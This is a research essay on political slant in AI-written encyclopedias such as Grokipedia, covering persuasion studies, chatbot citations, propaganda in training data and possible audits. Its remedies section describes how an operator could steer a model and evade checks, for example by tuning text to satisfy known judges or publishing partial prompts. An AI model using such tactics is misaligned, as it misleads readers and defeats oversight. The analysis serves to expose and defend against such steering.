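The effect of the quiet arguments did not grow over seven weekly surveys, and in each one it was too small to distinguish from zero. Velez and colleagues also used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the assistant would have an opening to persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive exchanges as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The effect was larger among people with a recent opening, which suggests that it fades. But these people also chose to talk about different topics from the others, so the comparison isn't a fair test of fading.

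This result counts against the idea that small effects compound, but participants had very little exposure. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the conversations it could have influenced, typically for about 54 words. Four in ten participants never saw a mention, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. The experiment therefore shows that a few passing remarks have little cumulative effect, but it didn't test the effect of a few hundred slanted articles.

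An encyclopedia also has an advantage over a chatbot in spreading a slant. The assistant needed a suitable conversation to come up, and only 0.04 percent of users' conversations were about abortion. Someone who opens an encyclopedia article on abortion has already chosen the subject, and everyone who reads as far as the slanted text sees it. The social media test is closer to this situation, because the conversation was about the slanted subject from the start. Its effect of 0.17 was close to the 0.14 of the default history summary, and about 60 percent of the 0.17 remained after three weeks.

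Few people will look up the same former mayor every week, however, so repetition would have to come from different entries with the same slant. A reader might keep finding, for instance, that mayors from Orrell's party "shut" libraries while their opponents "streamlined" them. People judge a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, even in other words. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. A model that writes every entry could produce such repetition even if no one intended it.

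Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested how well repetition persuades people when an AI varies the wording. They showed 1,200 people social media posts from two disinformation campaigns, one claiming that an American election was stolen and the other that a pandemic was planned. Some people saw the same message copied word for word, and others saw ChatGPT's paraphrases of it. Neither group became significantly more likely to believe the claims overall, though the paraphrases had more effect on Republicans' belief in the exact claims than on Democrats'. However, people who saw the paraphrases thought slightly more of the public agreed with the campaign's story.

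Most participants already thought these claims were false, and the illusory truth effect is strongest when people are unsure. A framing such as "shut" or "streamlined" is not false, so readers would have less reason to reject it. Repetition might persuade readers of an encyclopedia more than it persuaded these participants, but nobody has measured this.

The best evidence for a cumulative effect comes from a task very different from reading reference text. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), people judged whether sets of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's verdict. Over 300 rounds, they changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and their own judgements became more biased. They saw the AI's verdict moments after every decision, a far more concentrated exposure than an encyclopedia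 reader would get.

### Small shifts across many readers

A slant could also matter if it changes each reader's mind only slightly but reaches enough people. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that a single biased model could sway a whole population's position on a policy. Velez and colleagues estimated that eight weeks of quiet arguments would move support for a basic income by 1 percentage point, though the true figure could easily be zero. They note that an effect that small could matter in a close election. Their estimate for the openly persuasive conversation was 21 points.

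Suppose that 100,000 people vote in Port Ansel, that 5,000 of them have read the hostile entry on Orrell, and that it leads 1 percent of those readers to switch to her opponent. She loses 50 votes and her opponent gains 50, which changes the gap between them by 100 votes, or 0.1 percentage points. That would decide only a very close race, and Orrell, with 54 percent of the vote, would still have won easily. The effect depends heavily on how many voters read the entry, and for most local politicians that is probably far fewer than the 5 percent assumed here.

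The sum also assumes that nothing pulls readers the other way, but most voters will also hear from newspapers, neighbours and the candidates. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested slanted text that appeared among other sources. The researchers showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results on debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none. Even with other results on the page, summaries that stressed benefits moved attitudes 0.25 standard deviations in favour, and those that stressed harms moved them 0.27 against, compared with no summary.

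The position of a summary on the page mattered a little. Summaries of harms influenced attitudes more at the top than in the middle, but for summaries of benefits the difference could have been due to chance. Summaries of benefits also had more influence on people who knew less about the topic, which again suggests that slant is a greater concern in obscure entries. Summaries of harms changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while the effects of summaries of benefits on both were too small to detect. A shift in attitude may therefore not lead to a shift in votes.

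Search results are weak competition, though, because people can skim past them. A better test would give one group a slanted entry, a second group a balanced one, and a third group the slanted entry followed by a newspaper article or another encyclopedia that contradicts it. If the third group's views ended up close to the second group's, a single slanted encyclopedia would matter much less in a country with many sources than in one where the government blocks the alternatives.

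Testing whether the effects of slant accumulate would take longer. Researchers could give several thousand people either a slanted or a balanced copy of an encyclopedia to use for their own questions over several months. They would then ask participants what they thought of the politicians they had looked up, similar politicians they hadn't, and the parties in general. Velez and colleagues have shown that an experiment on this scale is feasible. A study as precise as theirs could reliably detect an overall effect of about 0.05 standard deviations.

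### Does it help to know?

Telling readers that an AI wrote the text seems to make little difference. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The effect differed by only 0.1 points between the AI label and no label, and by about 1 point between the AI and human labels, which could have been due to chance.

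The word "expert" may have made the AI label reassuring, though older participants reacted worse to it than to the human label. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) reviews health research in which an "AI-written" label made messages less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. Karell and colleagues also varied whether readers knew that an AI had written the history summaries, and found no significant difference in recall. An AI label identifies the writer but not the text's slant, so even readers who take it seriously wouldn't know what to correct for.

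Warnings about bias have had mixed results. Digital Watch reports that in the experiments on writing assistants, telling people about the AI's bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift. Fisher and colleagues found that 54 percent of people who used a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and that these people were influenced about as much as the rest. But the sample was too small to rule out that recognising the bias gives some protection, and people who spot bias may differ in other ways from people who don't. Participants who said they knew more than most about AI seemed slightly harder to influence.

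Velez and colleagues also cite two 2026 papers that point the other way. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a model persuades people less when they perceive it as politically biased, and Orchinik and Rand found that a brief lesson about AI gives some protection. Perhaps believing that a model favors the other political side makes people warier than a general warning does. Readers who know about Musk's politics might then discount what Grokipedia says about Democrats, while his admirers might trust it more. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction.

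Readers may also sense a slant without being warned about it. In the eight-week experiment, people with the slanted assistant were slightly more likely to say that it seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, with effects of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. They also said they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as the other participants trusted theirs, and they sent it about as many messages.

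## How far does an encyclopedia's slant travel beyond its readers?

Grokipedia has few direct readers compared with Wikipedia. Its slant can still reach people who never visit the site, because chatbots cite its articles and AI companies may train new models on them. Translation can also carry a slant into other languages. There is good evidence that text spreads in these ways, but much less evidence that it keeps a political slant when it does.

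### Grokipedia's own readers

Grokipedia had more than 460,000 visits from the United States on 28 October 2025, the day after its launch, according to estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb. Two weeks later it was getting about 35,000 visits a day. Its traffic from Google then rose from 19 clicks in all of November to about 3.2 million a month by January 2026, according to estimates by SEO Engico, a marketing firm.

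This did not last. In February, Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* (2026) reported that the site was falling quickly in Google's rankings and that a search for "Grokipedia" could bring up Wikipedia first. According to Stan Ventures' *The Rise and Fall of Grokipedia*, Ahrefs, which sells search traffic data, estimated that visits from search fell from 1.16 million in February to fewer than 210,000 by April.

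Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) describes this as a familiar pattern, in which sites that publish AI-written text in bulk often rise quickly in Google and then plummet once its systems adjust. If that is what happened, Grokipedia lost these readers because of how it produces its articles, not because of the articles' politics. Its search traffic has risen and fallen since, dropping sharply again between August and September 2026.

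Similarweb estimated that Grokipedia had 6.7 million visits from all sources in June 2026, making it the 11,022nd most visited website in the world. DiResta and Robertson consider this substantial for a site less than a year old. It is also far more than the April figure for search would suggest. Most visitors may now arrive in other ways, such as through links on X, or the two firms' methods may give very different results.

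Grokipedia's own view counts are higher still, and hard to believe. DiResta and Robertson found that the site had recorded over 83 million views of its Barack Obama entry and 16 million of its Musk entry. If every month since the launch had been as busy as June, the whole site would have had about 60 million visits by early August. Unless earlier months were much busier, the counts must include a lot of automated traffic, so they are a poor guide to how many people read an entry.

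Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, used Ahrefs' data to estimate that search engines bring Wikipedia about 2.1 billion page views a month, compared with 1.3 million for Grokipedia.

### When chatbots cite it

Chatbots with web access also retrieve pages to help answer questions, and they usually link to a few of the pages they found. If one of those pages is a Grokipedia entry, its text can shape the answer even if the user never opens the entry or chooses it as a source.

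In January 2026 the Guardian reported that GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, had cited Grokipedia nine times while answering just over a dozen questions. A week later the Verge published figures from Ahrefs, which beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes. Ahrefs gave ChatGPT 13.6 million prompts. More than 263,000 of the answers, or about 2 percent, cited Grokipedia, while 2.9 million, or 21 percent, cited English Wikipedia.

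| Ahrefs' estimates | Grokipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT answers citing it, January 2026 | 263,000 | 2.9 million | 11 times |
| Citations across several AI systems, March 2026 | 356,200 | 24.9 million | 70 times |
| Monthly page views from search, March 2026 | 1.3 million | 2.1 billion | 1,615 times |

Grokipedia gets about 23 times as many AI citations per unit of search traffic as Wikipedia does. Law concludes that Grokipedia has a relatively strong influence on AI citations for its size, but a relatively weak one on people.

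Citation counts don't measure how many people see the citations, though. Ahrefs chooses the prompts it tests, and thousands of users may ask one of those questions while nobody asks another. A second marketing firm, Profound, estimated that Grokipedia accounted for only 0.01 to 0.02 percent of ChatGPT's daily citations, according to Storyboard18. If an average answer had ten citations, Ahrefs' count would imply about 0.2 percent, at least ten times Profound's estimate. The two firms probably asked ChatGPT different kinds of questions, and neither sample may reflect what people actually ask.

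AI systems also differ in how they use Grokipedia. Ahrefs found it cited in about 8,600 answers from Google's Gemini but only 567 AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. Jim Yu, who runs the analytics firm BrightEdge, told The Verge that AI Overviews usually list Grokipedia alongside several other sources, while ChatGPT often lists it among the first. A slanted entry should therefore affect ChatGPT's answers more, because it has less competition from other sources there.

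People who read an AI summary do not always go on to read its sources, and those who don't cannot notice what the source article left out. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Washington estimated that AI Overviews had cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5 percent, though Google disputes their method.

Grokipedia's operator does not control this route, however, because it can rewrite every article but cannot make Google or OpenAI use them. Malte Landwehr of Peec AI, a company that tracks sites' visibility in AI answers, found that ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode began recommending Grokipedia less often in late January and early February, just as it was losing visibility in Google search. If chatbots find their sources through search rankings, a search company that demotes a site can also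 remove much of that site's influence on AI answers.

### Does the slant come along?

A citation shows that a chatbot retrieved an article, but not whether it repeated the article's slant. Many Grokipedia articles began as copies of Wikipedia's, and a chatbot that cites one of those may pass on little except Wikipedia's framing. Law compared 10,000 pairs of articles on the same topics from the two encyclopedias and found an average similarity of 0.79, on a scale where unrelated pairs scored about 0.62. A chatbot could also take only a birth date from a thoroughly slanted biography.

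Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether Dana Orrell was a good mayor, and the search returns the hostile entry, the auditor's report and some articles from the *Courier*. The chatbot can use the auditor's report to add what the entry left out about the road contract. If the search returns only the hostile entry, the chatbot may replace "shut" with a milder word, but it cannot add that the auditor found no sign of personal gain. Omissions should therefore survive this kind of retelling better than loaded words do.

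The Guardian's test gives the best published examples of Grokipedia's content reaching ChatGPT's answers. When asked about the Iranian phone company MTN-Irancell, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia and made stronger claims about the company's links to the government than Wikipedia does, including a link to the supreme leader's office. It also repeated false details about the historian Richard Evans's role as an expert witness in the libel case brought by the Holocaust denier David Irving. But it did not cite Grokipedia when the reporters tried to get it to repeat misinformation about subjects such as HIV or media bias against Donald Trump.

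The Evans answer is a factual error, and the Iranian one differs in emphasis, with no obvious connection to Musk's politics. The test shows that Grokipedia's version of a subject can replace Wikipedia's in a chatbot's answer, but not that its political slant appears there too. It was also a small test of one model, and the reporters picked the questions. Yasseri, a co-author of one of the audits of Grokipedia, warns that citing the site risks reinforcing its biases because "fluency is easily mistaken for reliability", Trinity College Dublin reported.

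Nobody seems to have measured this on a larger scale, though it would not be difficult. Researchers could ask a chatbot about several hundred politicians twice, once with Grokipedia among its search results and once with the site blocked, and compare the lean of the answers. By a rough estimate, the average effect might be small. Koch and Posztos found that Republicans' biographies were 0.126 further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. If Grokipedia replaced Wikipedia as one of five equally weighted sources, an answer might move right by about 0.025. If that happened in 2 percent of answers about Republicans, the average across all such answers would move by about 0.0005.

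Those averages obscure the most important cases. Analysts told The Verge that chatbots mostly cite Grokipedia for niche or very specific questions, and the citations Ahrefs counted in January were spread over about 95,000 entries, fewer than three for each. Chatbots are least likely to have four other good sources for these niche questions. In the survey experiments on slanted text, people also seemed easier to influence on subjects they knew little about.

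### Learning from slanted text

A slant in the training data can also become a latent bias in the model. An answer that reflects that bias will have no citation, so neither the user nor an auditor can trace the slant to its source.

The most direct evidence comes from Chinese state media. In *Propaganda is already influencing large language models* (2025), Hannah Waight, Margaret Roberts, Joshua Tucker and colleagues found large amounts of material from the Communist Party's Publicity Department in publicly available Chinese-language training data. The department often gives newspapers across the country the same text to print. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from this material much more often than phrases from other documents, which suggests that the models had memorised them.

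This alone doesn't show that propaganda changes a model's answers, so the team trained a publicly downloadable model further on state propaganda. The model then gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and political institutions. The team also asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English, and the Chinese answers were more positive. That gap could partly reflect the views of people who write in Chinese, but the extra training shows that propaganda alone can make a model's answers more favourable.

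This would be harder for Grokipedia. Newspapers and websites all over China repeat official texts, so a developer who wanted to exclude them would have to recognise them in thousands of places. Grokipedia's articles sit mostly on one site, which a developer can exclude with one line in a filter. None of the leading AI companies seems to have disclosed whether it trains on Grokipedia.

If a company included the whole site in its training data, it would add about 24 billion words, assuming six million articles at the average length in Law's sample, about 3,900 words. That is around five times as much text as English Wikipedia, but well under 1 percent of the trillions of words in a modern training set. An equal amount of neutral text nearly eliminated the rightward shift in Graham and colleagues' experiment, so dilution on this scale might leave very little of the site's slant. But a model's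 training data may include only one or two pages about a mayor like Orrell, and a single encyclopedia entry about him would hardly be diluted.

Grokipedia's operator can train its own models on the encyclopedia. Musk's plan to have Grok rewrite human knowledge and to then train Grok on the result amounts to this. Grokipedia would then influence Grok's answers on X even if every other AI company ignored it.

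### Grooming or a gap in the record?

Researchers disagree about how easily an outsider can influence chatbots by publishing in bulk. The main case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. Because the sites have few human readers, the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, suggested that they may exist to feed material to AI systems, which it called "LLM grooming".

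In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Some answers linked to the network's sites, so at least part of the effect came from web searches rather than training.

Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They tested four chatbots and found that only 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed. The references came mainly in answers to narrow questions on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. They concluded that the chatbots were filling these gaps, known as data voids, and that the network had not manipulated them in any general way.

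The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard starts from false claims already in circulation and includes leading questions and prompts from users who want the chatbot to produce misinformation. Its results show what can go wrong, but they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter the problem. The lower figures are better evidence of that, though they come from only four chatbots and a small set of prompts.

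The two explanations call for different remedies. If bulk publishing changes a model's general slant, AI companies have to keep the material out of their training data, but if chatbots cite such sites only when they find nothing better, a few good articles on the neglected subject would be enough. The evidence on Grokipedia fits the second explanation better, since chatbots cite it mostly on obscure questions. This is only partly reassuring, because an encyclopedia with six million articles covers many subjects on which little else exists.

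### Slant in translation

Baidu launched BaiduWiki, an international version of its Chinese encyclopedia, on 30 January 2026. It is available in English, French, Spanish, Russian and Japanese, and it passed one million articles within days. Baidu used AI agents, including its own ERNIE model, to help translate the articles from Baidu Baike, its Chinese encyclopedia. Baidu Baike has more than 30 million articles, which have to meet the Chinese government's content rules.

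People alone could hardly have translated on this scale. If the articles averaged 500 words and a translator managed 2,500 words a day, one person would need about 900 years to translate a million of them into a single language. Human translators would also notice what an article left out, and some might object.

Even an accurate translation can carry a slant. If a Chinese article omits an event, its Spanish translation will too, and the Spanish reader may not know which rules the original writer was following. BaiduWiki contains only a small fraction of Baidu Baike's articles, so someone had to decide what foreigners would see. Baidu says the aim is to help international users understand Chinese culture. A selection heavy on food, poetry and temples would contain few politically sensitive statements and still present the country in a favourable light.

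Nobody seems to have audited BaiduWiki's articles yet. An audit could compare them with the Chinese originals, to see what the translation changed, and with Wikipedia's articles in the same language. The site's readership outside China is also unclear. Baidu reported a 37 percent rise in searches by overseas users in the first week, which means little without a starting figure. Unlike readers in China, readers of the translated editions can usually also open Wikipedia.

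### What happens when Wikipedia changes

Three field experiments show that encyclopedia text can change what people do. In each, researchers randomly chose which Wikipedia articles to publish or improve, then looked for effects outside the site.

In *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017), Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley tested whether Wikipedia influences the wording of chemistry papers. They had graduate students write articles on topics that Wikipedia lacked, published a random half and held back the rest. They then compared the wording of both groups with that of later chemistry journal papers. The papers' wording moved closer to the published articles than to the unpublished ones. Scientists had evidently picked up language and ideas from Wikipedia, even though they rarely cite it.

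Thompson and a group of legal scholars used the same design for *Trial by Internet* (2022), a study of Irish judges. Law students and their teachers wrote more than 150 articles on decisions of the Irish Supreme Court, and the team put a random half online. Having an article online increased a case's citations in later judgments by more than 20 percent. The increase came mainly from the High Court, whose judges are bound by Supreme Court decisions and have heavy caseloads. The reasoning in some judgments also echoed the wording of the articles.

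For *Wikipedia Matters*, Marit Hinnosaar, Toomas Hinnosaar and colleagues added about two paragraphs and some photographs to articles on randomly chosen Spanish cities, in several foreign-language editions. They then checked whether, for example, German tourists visited cities more often if their German articles had been expanded. The additions increased overnight stays by about 9 percent in the tourist season, mostly in cities whose articles had been very short.

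These results are stronger than those of the survey experiments because they concern real decisions by people who did not know they were in a study. The judges and chemists were also experts in what they were reading about. But the experiments changed whether information was available, not how it was framed. A judge who cites a case after finding it on Wikipedia may still read the decision and form their own view. The echoes of the articles' wording are closer to a framing effect, since a writer who borrows a summary also borrows its emphasis.

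The effects also depended on people finding the articles and trusting them. Wikipedia usually appears near the top of search results, and readers have had two decades to learn roughly how reliable it is. If the same articles on Irish cases had appeared on Grokipedia, and their effect had shrunk in proportion to search traffic, citations of those cases would have risen by about 0.01 percent instead of 20 percent. If the effect had shrunk in proportion to AI citations, the rise would have been about 0.3 percent. These estimates are crude, but they show how much of Wikipedia's influence comes from its position as well as its text.

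Grokipedia could in principle benefit from that trust if its text got into Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors have largely prevented this by deprecating Grokipedia as a source, partly because so much of its text came from Wikipedia.

### Is the influence overstated?

The philosopher Carolina Flores thinks the alarm about Grokipedia is exaggerated. In *Grokipedia Won't Destroy Knowledge, but it Might Divide Us More* (2025), she compares it to Conservapedia, which a conservative activist founded in 2006 to counter Wikipedia's supposed liberal bias and which never became a serious rival. The LSE Impact Blog (2025) lists several other challengers, including Google's Knol and Sanger's Citizendium, most of which had limited or local success. Baidu Baike is the major exception, and it benefits from the Chinese government's block on Wikipedia.

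Flores also cites research by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, who warn that public debate tends to overstate how much harmful content people see online. Fake news sites make up only about 0.1 percent of the average American's media consumption once television is included, and people who seek out such content account for most of that exposure. People also judge sources by what they already believe. Flores therefore expects those who dislike Musk to avoid Grokipedia, and those on the far right to use it to justify views they already hold. On this account, the main danger is that a small group with allies in government becomes harder to reason with.

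Traffic figures have so far supported this scepticism about Grokipedia's direct readership. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) also suggests that few people read it, because the months without edits drew little attention. This evidence is limited, since a reader of the entry on Alexander the Great would have had no reason to notice. But if millions of people had relied on Grokipedia for current events, a whole summer without updates would very likely have drawn more complaints.

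The argument is less convincing for AI answers, which Flores did not discuss. People can avoid a site they distrust, but someone who asks ChatGPT about an Iranian company does not choose its sources and may not look at the links. The figure for fake news also does not apply well to framing, because an entry that contains only true statements would not count as fake news.

For now, Grokipedia's influence through other companies' AI systems also appears to be small. In Ahrefs' tests, chatbots cited it in at most about one in fifty answers, and less often after it fell in Google's search results. The same slant would be much more serious in an encyclopedia that ranked as high in search results as Wikipedia does. It would also be much more serious if Grokipedia's operator had Grok answer users on X mainly from Grokipedia, which no search engine could prevent.

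## What would make steering visible or harder to do?

An operator can steer an encyclopedia through the model's instructions, its training, the sources it uses, the choice of articles to rewrite and the handling of readers' corrections. Each proposed remedy covers only one or two of these, so a determined operator could switch to another method. Some remedies would still be worthwhile because they would make steering harder or leave evidence of it.

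### Permanent histories

The simplest proposal is to keep a public copy of every version of every article, as Wikipedia does. Gildersleve (2025), in *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia’s future*, counted 185 updates to Donald Trump's Wikipedia article in the three weeks after Grokipedia's launch. Anyone can still compare the text before and after each update.

Grokipedia's log of suggestions doesn't record what a mass rewrite changed, though its explanations of edits can be fuller than Wikipedia's. Quillette's *AI and the Wiki Wars* (2026) describes how its author suggested cutting a few redundant words, and Grok made the change within a minute and wrote 229 words explaining why. But the same model writes both the edit and the explanation, and the explanation may not mention the instructions that led to the edit.

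Suppose the entry on Dana Orrell once included the auditor's finding that she gained nothing from the road contract, but a later version left it out. With a full history of the entries, a researcher could find the date of the change and check whether entries on other mayors from her party lost similar sentences that day. If they did, and the operator had just changed the model's instructions, that would be much better evidence of steering than the slant alone.

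Outside libraries should keep copies of Grokipedia, because an operator that holds the only record of past versions can edit that record too. The full text would fit on an ordinary hard disk, since at 7,000 words an article it comes to about 250 gigabytes.

An operator could get around an edit history by having the model reword every article at once, which would hide the one deletion that mattered among dozens of harmless changes in each entry. An edit history also can't reveal a slant that was there from the first version.

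### Publishing the instructions

After Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025, xAI began publishing its system prompts. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* welcomed this and argued that people have a right to know what an AI has been told to do. Of the eight developers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only xAI and Anthropic published the prompts of their leading chatbots.

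xAI's repository has large gaps, however. In November 2025 it held prompts for the Grok chatbot and the Grok account on X, but the Future of Life Institute lists none for Grokipedia. By September 2026, xAI's page on GitHub, the site that hosts the repository, showed no update since 18 November 2025, although the company had released Grok 4.5 in July. That may be why Willison wrote in spring 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing the prompts of its chat products.

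The repository was incomplete even when xAI was updating it. The company blamed the "MechaHitler" incident partly on a line telling Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct. According to Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, that line is not in the history of the published prompts. He recommended that xAI update the repository automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

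Even a complete prompt would be only partial evidence of steering. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* points out that a prompt shows what the developer intends, while its effect on the output varies with the task, the wording and the model. An operator could also publish a bland prompt and train the slant into the model.

Outsiders could test whether a published prompt is complete if the operator also sold access to the same version of the model. They would give the model the published prompt and the same sources, have it rewrite several hundred biographies, and compare the results with the site's versions. If the site's versions leaned consistently further right, the published instructions would be missing something.

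### Disclosing sources and training

Auditors can already count the sources cited in an article's footnotes. DiResta cites a finding by Mantzarlis that 85.3 percent of Grokipedia's articles on controversial subjects use at least one source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, compared with 53 percent on Wikipedia. But auditors can't count the sources that the model found and left out. Quillette, which is broadly sympathetic to Grokipedia, calls Grokipedia's way of evaluating sources "largely a black box".

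Grokipedia's known sourcing rules show why disclosure matters. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, reports that Grokipedia gives low priority to sources that have "emotional bias", use labels like "pseudoscience", or leave out alternative perspectives. Under these fair-sounding rules, a medical journal would lose priority for calling a quack cure pseudoscience.

Another rule favours anyone who publishes a lot about themselves. Prospect explains that Grokipedia accepts people's own statements as primary sources, so Musk's account of his motives can displace press reports about him. The effect also appears in Grokipedia's article on Quillette, where 31 of the 43 sources come from the magazine itself, compared with 3 of 28 in Wikipedia's article. Quillette considers this an improvement, since Wikipedia's article consists almost entirely of what competitors have written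 about the magazine.

The most useful disclosure would be a log of every search result the model received for an article, including those it ignored. The log for Orrell's entry would show whether the auditor's report was missing from the search results or was left out because of the model or its instructions. An operator could get around this by ranking unwelcome sources so low that they never reach the log, so anyone checking the reference work would have to run the same searches themselves.

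Fine-tuning is harder to disclose usefully. Anthropic has published some of the character traits it trains Claude to have, including answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Outsiders can test the model against such statements, but the statements depend on the company's honesty. Publishing the training examples might not help either. Graham and colleagues shifted a model using 200 economics answers, and a reviewer could have read them all without objecting to any.

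### Audits that an operator cannot easily prepare for

Repeated audits are the best defence against slant in training, because auditors can measure the articles without knowing how the operator produced them. Outsiders can audit Grokipedia without permission, but the work is laborious because the site has no official interface for downloading articles. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* instead copied web pages at up to 100 requests a minute. At that speed, collecting six million articles would take about six weeks. Grokipedia's March rewrite happened in a day, so a full copy could easily mix two versions of the encyclopedia.

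A sample is quicker to audit, but it has to come from the articles most likely to be steered. Suppose an operator shifts 2 percent of articles by one standard deviation. The average across the whole site moves by only 0.02 standard deviations, and a random sample of 1,000 articles has a typical error of about 0.03, so the audit would probably miss the change. If the auditor sampled 1,000 articles from the affected 2 percent, the average shift would be 1.0, give or take 0.03. Audits should therefore concentrate on politicians, parties, the owner's companies and their competitors.

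The auditor also needs several judges. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Claude's ratings showed a much wider gap in neutrality between the two encyclopedias than Grok's did, so an operator that chose its own judge could truthfully report the smaller gap. The four judges rarely disagreed by more than one point on the five-point scale, but they could all miss the same bias, so people with different politics should also rate some of the articles.

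Judges of this kind also see one article at a time. An operator could have its model redraft each entry until the judges found its tone neutral, and the omissions would remain. A judge who read only the hostile entry on Orrell, for example, would not learn that the auditor cleared her of personal gain. Someone auditing the reference work could reduce this problem by giving the judge the main sources, or a rival encyclopedia's article, and asking what is missing. Keeping the choice of articles and judges secret until after the audit would also make it harder for the operator to prepare.

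### Several models, and people who disagree

An encyclopedia could have models from three different companies draft each article and then combine the drafts. If one company had slanted its model, an even blend would contain only a third of that slant. Blending does much less to reduce leanings that the models share. If their errors had a correlation of 0.77, as Spiro found in forecasting, combining three models would reduce the typical error by only 8 percent.

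Somebody also has to write the instructions and combine the drafts. An operator who does both can tell all three models to lead with the mayor's controversies, or keep the most hostile sentence from each draft. Using three models therefore protects against a slanted model, but the drafts must be public for it to protect against a slanted editor too.

Human review is slower, but it can include people whom the operator did not choose. Community Notes, the system on X that attaches corrections to posts, is the best-known method of getting opponents to review a text together. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. X's documentation gives the basic formula:

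predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics. Suppose raters are scoring a proposed sentence about Orrell. The baseline is 0.5, her supporters have a viewpoint of +1 and her opponents −1, and all raters are equally generous. If supporters rate the sentence 1 and opponents rate it 0, viewpoint explains the whole difference and the sentence's helpfulness is zero. This is true even if nine in ten raters are supporters, although a simple vote would then easily approve the sentence. If both groups rate it 0.95, its helpfulness is 0.45, which is above the 0.40 that X normally requires.

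An encyclopedia could let its model write and have people like these decide what appears. X has done something similar since July 2025, letting AI programs propose notes for people to rate. Agreement is hard to get, though. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found in 2025 that more than 90 percent of proposed notes never appeared. Grokipedia was receiving only about 216 suggestions a week from people in the summer of 2026, so the entry on a former mayor might never attract enough raters on both sides. The operator would also run the software and choose who took part, and it could rewrite the article afterwards.

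| Means of control | What would expose or limit it | How an operator could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A published prompt that outsiders can rerun | Publish part of it, or put the slant into training |
| Fine-tuning | Audits, and drafts from other companies' models | Tune the text to satisfy known judges, or slant the combined draft |
| Choice of sources | Published source rules and search logs | Rank unwelcome sources too low to appear |
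| Rewriting selected articles | Full histories that outsiders hold | Reword every article at once |
| Rejecting corrections | Reviewers who usually disagree | Choose the reviewers, or rewrite the text later |

Histories and audits should probably come first, because outsiders can do much of the work and neither relies on the operator to describe its intentions accurately.

### How developers test their own models

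AI companies have begun to measure their models' political even-handedness. In October 2025, OpenAI described a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with the questions on each topic worded in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It used a model to check the answers for five kinds of bias. The closest to framing is asymmetric coverage, in which an answer emphasises one side of a question that has several. OpenAI reported about 30 percent less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. It also estimated that under 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias, but that is a share of all replies, including those on non-political subjects such as recipes and computer code.

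Anthropic published a different test in November 2025. It gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests that differ only in their politics, such as one for an essay defending a Republican policy and one for an essay defending the Democratic alternative. A judge model then checks whether the two replies are equally thorough and willing. Anthropic released the test for others to use and has continued to report results for later Claude models.

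| Model | Even-handed pairs in Anthropic's test |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a table in which two competitors beat its own models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, and GPT-5's grades for the same answers matched 92 percent of the time.

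A developer's test of a chatbot can't show that an encyclopedia built on the same model is neutral. Grok 4 was among the most even-handed models tested, yet all four judges in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, including Grok, found the encyclopedia that Grok writes less neutral than Wikipedia. Both results can be right, because a model may treat paired requests alike and still write slanted biographies if the operator's instructions or sources are slanted, or if it writes about every politician as their supporters would. The developer also decides which topics the test includes, what counts as balance and whether to publish a bad result.

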